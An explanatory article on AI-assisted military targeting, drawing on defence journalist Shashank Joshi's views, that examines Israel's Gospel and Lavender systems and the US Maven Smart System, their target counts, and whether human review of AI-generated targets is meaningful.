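# Shashank Joshi on AI-assisted targeting: Gospel, Lavender and Project Maven

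## Joshi's account of what AI does in war

AI-assisted targeting is the use of software to help armed forces find, sort and choose what and whom to strike. Much of the public argument concerns a few systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) described two that Israel has used in Gaza: the Gospel, which generates lists of buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which rates people by their suspected links to armed groups. The United States has the Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning platform built largely by the software company Palantir. Shashank Joshi, a British journalist who covers defence, has discussed the military uses of AI in interviews and lectures.

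Joshi joined The Economist in 2018 from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. He was the paper's defence editor for nearly eight years, until it made him Washington bureau chief in April 2026 (Roush, 2026, *Joshi named Washington bureau chief for The Economist*). Everything quoted from him below dates from his time as defence editor. His RUSI profile, *Shashank Joshi*, lists books on Iran's nuclear programme and India's armed forces, evidence to parliamentary committees, and regular lectures to officers at the UK Defence Academy.

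The Economist prints its articles without bylines, so readers cannot safely assume that an article reflects Joshi's personal opinion. His views have to be taken from places where he speaks or writes under his own name, mostly podcasts. Even there, he is often passing on what soldiers and engineers have told him. In one interview, he described his job as giving readers a sense of the debates among knowledgeable people rather than giving them the answers.

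A *kill chain* is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. A *decision-support system* is software that combines data and offers options, such as possible targets, to a person who decides. A *human in the loop* is a person who must approve each strike. All three can be present at once, as when software does most of the early work in a kill chain and a person approves each strike. How the Gospel is classified matters legally. SIGNAL Media, the magazine of an American military-communications association, carried a description of it as "neither a weapon nor a decision-making system" for the purposes of the laws of war.

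### Insight, autonomy and decision support

Joshi set out his scheme in an interview that Jordan Schneider published as *AGI and the Future of Warfare* on his podcast and newsletter, ChinaTalk. According to the episode note, Schneider (2025), *Trump's Pivot to Putin, AGI + The Future of Warfare*, it was recorded on 26 February 2025. The other guest was Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who had worked on emerging military technology in Joe Biden's Pentagon. Schneider asked whether artificial general intelligence would be a Manhattan Project moment, after which war would never be the same. Horowitz replied that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the combustion engine, and that anyone looking for the AI version of the nuclear weapon is missing the point.

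Joshi took that as given and split the technology's uses into insight, autonomy and decision support, though he acknowledged that one could split them "a million different ways".

Insight is the use of AI in intelligence. An army has more satellite images than its analysts can look at, so it uses software to go through them. Joshi's example was using AI to spot all the Russian tanks.

Autonomy is a machine doing something itself, with less human supervision or none. Joshi's example was terminal guidance in Ukraine. A pilot flies a small explosive drone by video link, which Russian jamming often cuts near the target. Ukrainian operators told Joshi that an elite, well-trained unit might hit with 70–75% of its drones, and an average pilot with perhaps 15–20%. With terminal guidance, object-recognition software on the drone takes over for the last few hundred metres, or in some cases up to two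 kilometres, so jamming near the target no longer matters. He put the hit rate for these systems at above 80%, after about 30 minutes of training.

At a hit rate of 15–20%, an average pilot uses five to seven drones for each hit, compared with 1.25 at 80%. Joshi thought this improvement changed the economics of attrition and would matter a good deal to shrunken European armies with no reserves to train. However, the low figures came from operators, while he based the high one on what he was seeing among the companies and other bodies building the guidance systems, which have an obvious interest in a high figure.

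Joshi describes decision support as the ability of AI to "organize, coordinate, and synchronize the business of warfare". It can be as small as a network linking sensors to weapons for a single company or battalion, or it can cover a whole theatre. His example of the larger kind was the system that the American military's European Command and 18th Corps had been using to help Ukraine for three years. They used it to combine Russian phone records, radio-frequency data, satellite images and radar returns into one picture, which helped commanders act faster and more effectively than the other side.

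Joshi said people should look for transformative applications in decision support, even though he found it the hardest category to define and thought that almost nobody outside the military understood command and control. He did not argue the point at length, but his reasoning seems to be that terminal guidance improves one kind of strike, whereas a better common picture affects what every unit does next. Horowitz agreed, and praised the American general Christopher Donahue as a visionary in this area. Joshi's evidence was weaker here than for autonomy, where he could give a before-and-after comparison. He supported the claim about decision support with an impressive example and his own judgement, but had no measure of how much faster or better the commanders became.

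Going by their published descriptions, the Gospel and Lavender fall under insight and decision support because they process intelligence and produce a list for a person. Maven belongs there too. Joshi did not classify the systems himself in that conversation.

He had also cast some doubt on how clearly the categories can be separated. On 10 February 2025, about two weeks before the ChinaTalk recording, he had a half-hour slot on "AI on the Battlefield Today" at the military sessions held alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris (French Ministry of Armed Forces, *AI Action Summit*). According to Tilenni (2025), in *Paris AI Action Summit*, he said that soldiers need training in these tools and that context matters because forces can use the same weapon in very different environments. He also said that the line between AI suggestions, on the intelligence side, and AI decisions, on the command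 side, is becoming blurred, which makes human control harder to maintain.

That last point is central to the dispute over targeting software. People usually defend decision-support systems by saying that the systems only make suggestions. If suggestions shade into decisions, calling a system "decision support" does not settle who is in control, and one has to look at what people do with the suggestions they receive. Tilenni covers the point in a single clause, without Joshi's reasons for it or any examples he gave.

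### Cluttered and uncluttered battlefields

Joshi made the point about context more concretely on ChinaTalk. He had been saying that one-way attack drones looked able to do the job of an anti-tank missile for much less money. He qualified this by saying that many of the battlefields people had in mind were "in some ways uncluttered". On a stretch of the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, he said, anything that moves is going to be a Russian military vehicle, and "you're not going to accidentally hit a school bus full of children". In a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, recognition software would be looking for ships in a strait that civilians had left.

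Cities are different, and Joshi said urban warfare is not going away. He imagined fights over Tallinn and Taipei, and "cluttered, complex, multi-layered subterranean environments like Gaza, like Beirut". He worried a lot more about how long it will take for autonomy to suffice in those places.

Horowitz agreed, and said he had argued for years that urban warfare is the last place anyone would see autonomous weapons. His reason was mainly technical. Moral issues aside, he said, telling who is who in a city is "way harder" than working out whether something is an enemy ship or plane on a relatively clear battlefield. Unlike a tank, a fighter in a city may look like anyone else, so appearance gives object-recognition software little useful information.

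Joshi and Horowitz differed a little on timing. Joshi said the Royal Air Force does not expect an autonomous fighter aircraft to be viable before 2040, though he allowed that this might be "ultra conservative". He said aircraft take so long to build that governments have to decide now, before they know whether the technology will be good enough. Horowitz suspected that armed forces are underestimating how quickly AI will advance, but that slow design, manufacturing and budgeting could delay such aircraft even if the software were ready.

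The contrast is sound, but it depends more on who is present than on the terrain. Joshi gave a counter-example a year later, during the American and Israeli war on Iran. In ChinaTalk's *Iran*, from March 2026, he described the Strait of Hormuz as congested with civilian shipping and said Iran could lay mines there from ordinary fishing boats. Hormuz is open sea, but it is also a very cluttered battlefield. If an invasion began before civilian traffic had cleared the Taiwan Strait, the strait might look more like Hormuz than like the empty water he and Horowitz had pictured.

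When Joshi mentioned Gaza, he was talking about autonomy, meaning machines that pick out and attack a target with little or no supervision, so his remark is not a verdict on the Gospel and Lavender. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a piece highly critical of the Israeli army, says that Israel is not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza and that intelligence units use the software to rank people and infrastructure by likely affiliation with militants. A reader could reasonably infer that what makes a city hard for an autonomous drone also makes it hard for software that compiles lists, but Joshi does not say this.

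Joshi later told the Indian newspaper Business Standard that models needing less computing power can run on hardware in the field, so that a single surveillance drone could make "powerful inferences" by itself, or an intelligence officer could carry a capable AI agent into a remote area. *The hyperwar is here* (Khan and Kumar, 2026) quotes these remarks directly after a sentence introducing the Gospel and Lavender, but they are not about either system. He also says that predictive models of individuals are "newer and less established", but that he sees no reason why they could not outperform human analysts at guessing, say, which route a target will take. Predicting the route of a known target is a different task from deciding whether a person is a legitimate target at all, which is what Lavender's ratings bear on. Joshi does not judge either Israeli system by name in these interviews and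 quotations.

He has been more direct about Israel's general reliance on technology. In 2024 he wrote a review essay in Foreign Affairs, *How Israel fights and why military prowess doesn’t guarantee strategic success*. Discussing it on ChinaTalk, he admired how a poor, largely agrarian country had built missiles in the 1960s that could defeat Soviet ones, but said that in many cases innovation had not helped Israel strategically, or had even contributed to complacency.

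### Firepower and the counting of targets

Joshi's other reservation about fast targeting concerns ammunition. He cited a 2023 warning in the British Army Review that an enemy might field more formations than the army had sensors or long-range weapons to deal with. He told Schneider that an army can have "remarkable AI kill chains" that spot soldiers moving and pass the data to its weapons, but it does not have deterrence unless it has the firepower to strike those targets week after week.

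Suppose, for example, that software finds 500 valid targets a day and the guns can engage 100. Finding 1,000 would add no strikes, though it might allow a better choice of targets. Horowitz applied this point to procurement, arguing that building a force from only a few superb weapons means assuming a short war, and that a long war requires much larger stocks of munitions.

The argument holds when munitions are scarcer than targets, as in the case Joshi had in mind, a long war against a large army. But if an attacker has bombs to spare and is short of targets, then by the same logic, finding targets faster leads directly to more strikes.

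The Iran war gave Joshi an example where the firepower was available. By 12 March 2026, two weeks after it began, American commanders were reporting that 6,000 targets had been struck. Joshi complained on ChinaTalk that he was hearing such totals almost daily, as if the jump from 3,000 to 6,000 were "twice the winning". He agreed with James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who had compared such totals to the body counts of the Vietnam war. Joshi said a tally of targets measures inputs, not effects such as free navigation or a weaker grip on power in Tehran.

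But in the same conversation he clearly credited the campaign with suppressing Iran's ballistic-missile launches, called it much more successful than the hunt for Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and said the revolution in surveillance, precision strike and response time "is real". Iran's cheap Shahed attack drones were proving much harder to stop. A few days later he told Yascha Mounk (2026), a political scientist and podcast host, that the United States and Israel had been extremely successful militarily while their political objectives remained "confused and shifting".

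Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, also from March 2026, ties this complaint to Maven. It credits Joshi with the view that the campaign showed "operational excellence" but lacked a "causal mechanism" linking the targets to the aims of the war. It also credits him with a description of how the American military arrives at its targets, without saying where he gave it:

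1. A commander asks for targeting options for a particular scenario.
2. An intelligence directorate uses satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools.
3. A specialist known as a weaponeer matches targets to the munitions available.
4. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be.
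5. The planning directorate turns the database into a war plan.
6. The operations staff turn the plan into daily orders for the units that fly the missions.

According to Defense One, Maven is useful because it shortens at least some of these stages. The article attributes to Joshi the view that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which the military runs inside Maven, helps to synchronise the platform's other modules and models but does not itself recommend targets. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target. But the database and the no-strike lists are drawn up at step two, and if a school is missing from the no-strike list, the weaponeer and the lawyer will both rely on the same incomplete list.

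## How the systems produce targets, and how many

Intelligence staff use the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? early in a kill chain, when they are building up a stock of possible targets. Maven covers this stage too, along with the choice of weapon, the strike and the damage assessment. It is also much better documented. The Pentagon has demonstrated Maven in public, and the journalist Katrina Manson published a book about it in 2026 after hundreds of interviews. Most of what outsiders know about the Israeli systems comes from anonymous officers, and the army disputes important parts of their accounts.

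### The Gospel

In earlier wars in Gaza, the Israeli air force hit every target it knew of within a few weeks. In 2019 the government announced a targeting directorate to build a "bank" of targets before the next war. The analyst Noah Sylvia, in RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, put its staff at hundreds of soldiers and analysts. They combine drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and data on how people move and behave.

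The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, processes this material and recommends structures to attack. Human Rights Watch, drawing on press reports, lists four kinds of target: military sites, underground targets such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. Each recommendation reportedly comes with an estimate of civilian casualties. An analyst confirms the target and passes it to a commander, who approves or rejects it. The army says it aims for a "complete match" between the software's recommendation and the analyst's, but Sylvia noted that the army has not explained what happens when the two differ.

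The Gospel became widely known in November 2023 through an investigation by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. In the passage that Longreads (2023) reproduced, the two outlets reported that the system generates targets "almost automatically", far faster than was possible before. A former intelligence officer said it enabled a "mass assassination factory".

The army has confirmed this in outline. It described a very similar tool on its website in 2020 and named the Gospel there in 2023. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), it also said the system had helped it find enemy combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. It has not explained how the algorithm selects targets.

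Sylvia doubted at first that the Gospel could do as much as the reports suggested. To produce a finished target by itself, the software would have to accept many data formats, assess the reliability of each item, merge it all with existing records and estimate the civilian toll. Sylvia thought this might be technically feasible, but that an army was unlikely to trust software with such a broad job, particularly software that reportedly gives no reasons for its choices. Commanders would want several people to check each result, which would take up some of the time saved. Sylvia thought it much more likely that the software found patterns in the data and people then produced the targets.

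### Lavender and Where's Daddy?

*'Lavender'*, by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), relies on the accounts of six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets. They told him that the Lavender system marks suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential targets.

Most of the technical detail comes from two officers in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In February 2023 its head of AI and data science gave a presentation on a tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology.

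The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning. A program that sorts people into two groups normally learns from examples of both, such as known militants and known civilians. This tool has examples of only one group, the people whom the army already suspects of belonging to an armed group, and everybody else is unlabelled. The algorithm identifies which characteristics the suspects share, looks for them in the rest of the population, and gives each person a numerical score, which press reports put on a scale of 1 to 100. The method suits an army that has a list of suspects but no list of confirmed civilians. Without the second list, however, it is hard to know how many of the people the tool picks out are civilians.

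The other officer, Yossi Sariel, who commanded the unit, wrote a book in 2021 about a "target machine" much like Lavender. He wrote that a person's score might rise if, for example, they belonged to a chat group with a suspected militant or repeatedly changed phones or addresses. Outsiders do not know which signs Lavender uses.

Officers choose the score above which a person counts as a target. In +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham called this threshold arbitrary and said the program had scanned more than two million people. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000, a little under 2% of the population. This total depends on the threshold, so it is not an independent estimate of the size of the armed groups. If officers lower the threshold, the list gets longer even with no new information about Gaza.

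Where's Daddy? locates people already marked as targets by tracking their mobile phones, and alerts operators when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm any other technical details. Abraham's sources said that the army attacked people at home because they were easiest to find there. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out, from Abraham's own reporting, that the strike still depended on a check of the expected civilian harm.

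### The army's account of Lavender

In a 2024 reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said the database was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack, and that analysts had to verify each target independently.

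In both accounts, software combines intelligence about suspected militants and passes the result to an analyst. The accounts differ on whether the software also predicts who is a militant, and on how much work the analyst does afterwards. On prediction, the strongest evidence against the army is the Unit 8200 presentation, because an Israeli officer gave it before the war and had no reason to embarrass the army. It described a tool for finding new terrorists, which would presumably have to predict whether someone is one. The army could answer that the presentation concerned some other tool, or one it no longer used in the war. The presentation is not evidence about how carefully officers checked the results.

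The main sources for that are the officers Abraham interviewed. He said on the podcast that when he has only testimony for a serious claim, he wants at least three people to confirm it and often gets four or five. That is a reasonable standard, but readers cannot check whether he met it, and his publication openly campaigns against the conduct of the war. The Guardian's reports add little independent support because +972 shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

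More testimony came out in September 2026 in the documentary film *‘NAZA’*, whose title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and concealed their identities because the soldiers feared retaliation. The IDF rejected the allegations and said nobody could verify whether the speakers had served in the army. Three weeks later, it specifically denied letting AI select targets, according to *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026).

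Sylvia, who had been sceptical about the Gospel, moved some way towards the officers' account. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written nearly nine months into the war, Sylvia said that the reports on Lavender had challenged many earlier assumptions, though the facts were still disputed. The paper argued that even the database the army described would reasonably count as a decision-support system, and that analysts would need to know how it linked people and how reliable those links were. Sylvia concluded that Israel had used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than to make it more precise.

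Sylvia reasoned partly that Israel had struck so many targets that people could hardly have created, or at least thoroughly analysed, every one. That is suggestive, but a large staff with a large existing target bank could also strike a great many targets in the first weeks of a war. The argument gets stronger as the war goes on and the targets in the bank are used up.

### Maven, from drone video to Iran

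Project Maven began because American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more footage than analysts could view. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, proposed using AI to go through it, and a colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a demonstration model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The demonstration persuaded the deputy secretary of defence, who approved the project in April 2017. Kraus (2026) recounts this and the rest of the project's early history in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book.

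The first users, special forces in Somalia, found the software useless and disconnected it. It improved, and by the end of 2018 the military was using it at more than 60 sites. After its employees protested, Google, an early partner, decided that year not to renew its contract. Palantir then won much of the work with a platform that displayed the video, the AI's detections and other data together. The platform grew into the Maven Smart System. In 2020 the army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting.

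The war in Ukraine was Maven's first large test. By May 2022 the corps was using it to find Russian targets and pass them to the Ukrainians as "points of interest", a euphemism meant to avoid the impression that America was fighting Russia. The corps passed on 70 targets on some days and 267 on the busiest.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, gives the clearest description of how the platform works now:

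1. Maven takes in satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The American command for the Middle East was feeding it 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. People review and validate the labels.
3. A user selects a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, taking account of distance, fuel and time to strike.
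4. The user orders the strike from the same screen.
5. Sensors watch the result. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand. Much of the gain seems to come from combining those systems. Cukor said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. Software can save much of that gathering time even if it is poor at recognising tanks.

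Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and Claude has powered Maven's language-model functions since then. These let an analyst ask questions in ordinary English, find patterns across thousands of detections, and draft possible courses of action. An anonymous official told Manson that such models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but did not explain how anyone had measured either gain.

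Sources disagree about whether Claude helps choose targets. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders and rank them by strategic importance. According to Defense One, Joshi thinks Claude does not itself recommend targets. Both could be true if Claude passes on a commander's request and another module does the ranking. Press reports say the military used Claude through Maven in the Iran war, but no public account describes its role in any particular strike.

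In the podcast *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming—But Not as Fast as You Think*, Klonick, Feldstein and Patja (2026) discussed a report that Maven's use during the war had reached about 20 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, a day. That comes to nearly 60 million tokens for every target the Americans struck, so the figure is a poor guide to how anyone chose the targets.

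Claude's place in Maven is now in doubt. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court.

### The counts

The figures usually quoted for the Gospel come from Aviv Kochavi, Israel's chief of staff until January 2023. He said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day. Those figures imply a 730-fold increase, but not all of it can be credited to the software, because Kochavi was comparing ordinary years with days of fighting in May 2021, when the whole intelligence effort was on Gaza.

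Two days into the war in October 2023, Kochavi's successor, Herzi Halevi, told ministers that Israeli aircraft had already hit 1,500 targets. Binyamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, asked why they had not hit 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, quotes the exchange from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth.

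| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 a year, then 100 a day | New targets in Gaza, before the Gospel and with it | Aviv Kochavi |
| Up to 37,000 | People Lavender had marked at one stage | Israeli officers, in Abraham |
| 1,500 in 48 hours | Israeli strikes on targets in Gaza, October 2023 | Herzi Halevi, in Ben Daniel |
| 15,000 in 35 days | The same, to 10 November 2023 | Israeli army, in Ben Daniel |
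| Over 22,000 | The same, to mid-December 2023 | OPB |
| 267 in one day | Points of interest the Americans passed to Ukraine | Kraus |
| Over 1,000 in 24 hours | American strikes on targets in Iran, from 28 February 2026 | CSIS |
| Over 13,000 in 38 days | The same, for the campaign to early April | White House, in Klare |

These figures count different things. Software *generates* a target when it puts a person or building on a list. Officers *approve* it after whatever checks they make. Forces *strike* it if it is still there, a weapon is available and the commander still wants to. Targets drop out at every stage, and some approved ones wait in the target bank for months. So Lavender's 37,000 names do not mean 37,000 air strikes, and Kochavi's 100 a day was the number of targets produced, not bombed. The units also differ. Lavender counts people, several of whom might live in one building,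 while an American "target" could be a single radar or one building in a large base.

The totals for strikes are easier to compare. The American campaign in Iran hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Israel averaged about 430 a day over the first 35 days in Gaza, a far smaller place. Ben Daniel notes that this Israeli total was more than double that of the whole 51-day war of 2014, so the daily rate was at least roughly three times as high.

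The American pace also fell. The military struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day and had reached 6,000 by 12 March, an average of about 280 a day after the first. This would make sense if planners had prepared a long list before the war and struck much of it early. If so, the first day mainly tested how fast the Americans could deliver strikes. The later weeks, when they had to find launchers and commanders that had moved, would be a better test of how fast Maven finds targets.

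### Software, staff, munitions and policy

Halevi told Netanyahu that he was short of approved targets, not aircraft or bombs, so finding targets faster would bring more strikes. That was not true of the long war Joshi had in mind when he warned about ammunition. Ben Daniel argues that AI made up the shortage of targets, and that Israel could not have killed on such a scale without it.

The timing fits, but the army also changed its rules in the same weeks. Abraham said on the +972 Magazine podcast that Israel had previously confined assassinations to relatively senior figures, and that after 7 October it included any suspected member of the military wings. One of his sources described the logic as "quantity over quality". The source explained that rocket launchers, arms depots and tunnels might yield a few hundred targets, whereas 40,000 suspected militants have 40,000 homes. That increase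 follows from deciding that a junior member's home is worth bombing, and doesn't require AI. Pressure from superiors also raised the number of targets. An officer quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* recalled them shouting at the staff to "bring us more targets".

The army could not get the names of Hamas members just by changing its rules. Abraham said that at the start it had little idea who belonged to Hamas, and that it could not have mapped tens of thousands of people without AI. That seems right, at least at that speed. But the army already had AI targeting tools in the short Gaza war of 2021, when the older rule about seniority still applied, and it listed junior members en masse only after dropping that rule. Policy therefore looks like the larger cause of the increase in Gaza, with software making the policy workable. The evidence is not enough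 to put a percentage on either.

The best evidence that Maven needs fewer staff comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. CSIS quotes an assessment that the 18th Airborne Corps matched the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, but even a fifth of that reduction would be very large. CSIS also says that the 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran were ten times what was possible before Maven. It does not name the earlier campaign, and the comparison would also have to allow for how many aircraft and missiles were within range.

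Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, the guest on the podcast with Klonick and colleagues, doubts that many countries could repeat the American performance by buying the software. An army also needs sensors, trained models, data storage and the means to strike, which take years and a great deal of money. Even Israel, he said, ran out of server space for intercepted Palestinian phone calls and had to rent storage from Microsoft. Maven helped Ukraine find targets from the spring of 2022, but hitting them became easier once America also sent HIMARS launchers, which fire GPS-guided missiles.

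## Human review and error rates

Israel and the United States both say that people, not software, decide what their forces strike. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, quotes a March 2026 post by Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East. Cooper wrote that humans will always make the final decision to shoot, and that AI can cut work that took hours or days to seconds. The value of that final decision depends on what the person making it can still do at that speed.

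### Formal approval and meaningful review

An officer can formally approve a strike without knowing much about it, but the review is meaningful only if they would probably have rejected a bad target. To do that, they need to know why the software picked this person or building and how old the intelligence is, and they need time to compare it with other sources. They also need the authority to say no, and superiors who won't punish them for slowing things down.

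The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer in 1983 when a warning system reported incoming American missiles. He correctly judged that it was a false alarm. He had the power to override the system, and he knew enough to doubt it because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles than the handful on his screen. The Carnegie Council doubts that someone today could do the same, and warns that people lose the skill of questioning a system as they automate more of the work.

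*Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (2024), by the Israeli legal researchers Mimran and Dahan, defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely on or trust an AI's output too much. They think officers will struggle to avoid it in intense fighting, when they must decide quickly and under constant pressure to act. Even a diligent officer can develop this bias, because if the first 50 suggestions check out, checking the 51st feels like a waste of time. Katrina Manson describes an American artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, changed his mind, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target (GZERO Media, 2026).

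Official language does not specify how much review is enough. Diplomats and campaigners talk about "meaningful human control", while the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson considers the Pentagon's phrase vague and closer to supervising than to deciding. Mimran and Dahan want a second authority in the chain of command to approve each target separately, lawyers and other experts to examine it again, and the army to allow no exceptions.

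### The 20-second check

The officers Abraham interviewed described only one check on people Lavender had marked as suspected junior militants, which was whether the target was a man. The armed wings have no women, so staff treated a woman on the list as a probable mistake. The expected civilian deaths were estimated after this check. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. B. told Abraham of having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", as quoted by Arab News.

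Twenty seconds may be enough to establish somebody's sex, but that check could not catch the mistake B. called the most common, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man.

The number of targets does not fully explain why the checks were so short. Even 100 targets a day, at 20 seconds each, would take only 33 minutes, though B. presumably had other duties. Another officer said that verifying a senior commander was worth an intelligence officer's time, but verifying a junior militant was not. By that account, the checks were short because junior militants were judged to deserve less care.

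The IDF, by contrast, says that analysts verify each target independently. It also told the Guardian that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each target. Mimran and Dahan call the process in Abraham's report "a very preliminary one" and say the proposal then goes to a target room, where legal advisers, engineers, operational advisers and more senior intelligence officers revise it and sometimes reject it.

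The accounts conflict less if they describe different stages. An analyst could spend 20 seconds on a name and pass it to a room full of people who spend much longer on the strike. The accounts may also describe different periods. Before the war, several officers would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off. B., quoted by Common Dreams, said that "at first, we did checks" on Lavender's results too. About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, the army let officers adopt the lists automatically. Abraham later said on the +972 Magazine podcast that, for many months after that, the only supervision of the marking was a check of the target's sex.

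In *Expedient or Reckless?*, war-crimes researcher Christopher Elliott suggests another way to reconcile the two accounts. The army may have been describing how it designed the tools and the procedure, while the officers described how people used them in a war. He points out that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second check. He also doubts that the lawyers could have kept up with the strikes. The air force said it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott estimates that perhaps ten lawyers were reviewing targets at any one time, based on Mimran's estimate of at most 50 lawyers in total.

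That arithmetic is less damning than it looks, because ten lawyers handling 36 targets an hour have nearly 17 minutes for each. This is not long for a building in a crowded city, but it is 50 times B.'s 20 seconds, and officers had probably validated some of the targets before the war. Those 100 hours also came before the reported order to adopt Lavender's lists, so they are poor evidence about Lavender.

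A former American military lawyer named Cox criticized the article in a comment beneath it. He wrote that having a lawyer review every file is good practice but not always feasible in a large war, and that well-trained commanders can apply the law themselves. He also objected to Elliott's reliance on anonymous sources. Yet his own experience supports careful review. He had taken part in thousands of such reviews, and several times a concern he raised stopped a strike that he was sure would have killed civilians.

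The accounts still conflict on how junior targets were checked. The officers said they had permission to bomb if the target was a man and the expected civilian deaths were within the limit. If a target room also checked whether each man was a militant, then confirming his sex was not the only safeguard, and the officers were wrong about their own procedure. Mimran and Dahan rely here on the army's formal position, and the army's detailed assurances about extra approvals concern the Gospel. For junior targets in the early months, the officers' account is more convincing because they described what they did, while the army described what its directives require. The army's records of who opened each file, and for how long, could settle the matter.

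### Approval rates with Maven

Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that a targeting officer using Maven could sign off as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Some of the saving is harmless, since an officer who no longer copies coordinates between systems can work faster without thinking any less about each target. The figures do not separate time spent on such clerical work from time spent on judgement.

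More recent figures are higher, but they measure teams or whole systems. In May 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran part of Maven, said army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting targets they dismissed as well as those they chose (Breaking Defense (2025)). If a unit had a 20-person cell like the one in the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises, and all 20 only reviewed targets, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Manson wrote a year later that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them.

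CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence is that people can validate the AI's labels in the software, but it reports no test of how many mistakes they catch.

At the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a panel discussion three months into the conflict, Steve Feldstein estimated that human review took about 70 seconds per target. He based this on dividing a day by 1,000 strikes, which actually gives 86 seconds. The calculation assumes that one person reviewed every target in turn, around the clock, on the day of the strike. But several people may have worked at once, and staff vet *deliberate* targets in advance, sometimes years before a strike. *Dynamic* targets, such as a launcher that has just left a tunnel, appear during the fighting. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who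 led Project Maven in its early days, says the whole process for these targets, from discovery to approval, may take less than ten minutes.

Shanahan had no doubt that somebody should have checked each of the first day's 1,000 targets. He was more worried about rubber-stamping later in a war. In every American war, he said, commanders start asking for more targets after about two weeks, once they have worked through the prepared list. B. described much the same pressure in Gaza.

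### Lavender's 90%

According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that 90% belonged to Hamas. The army then approved the lists for general use.

Because the sample came from the people Lavender had marked, its error rate can be applied to the whole list. If one in ten of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, that is 3,700 people. If the sample was 300 people, sampling error alone means the true number could easily be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000.

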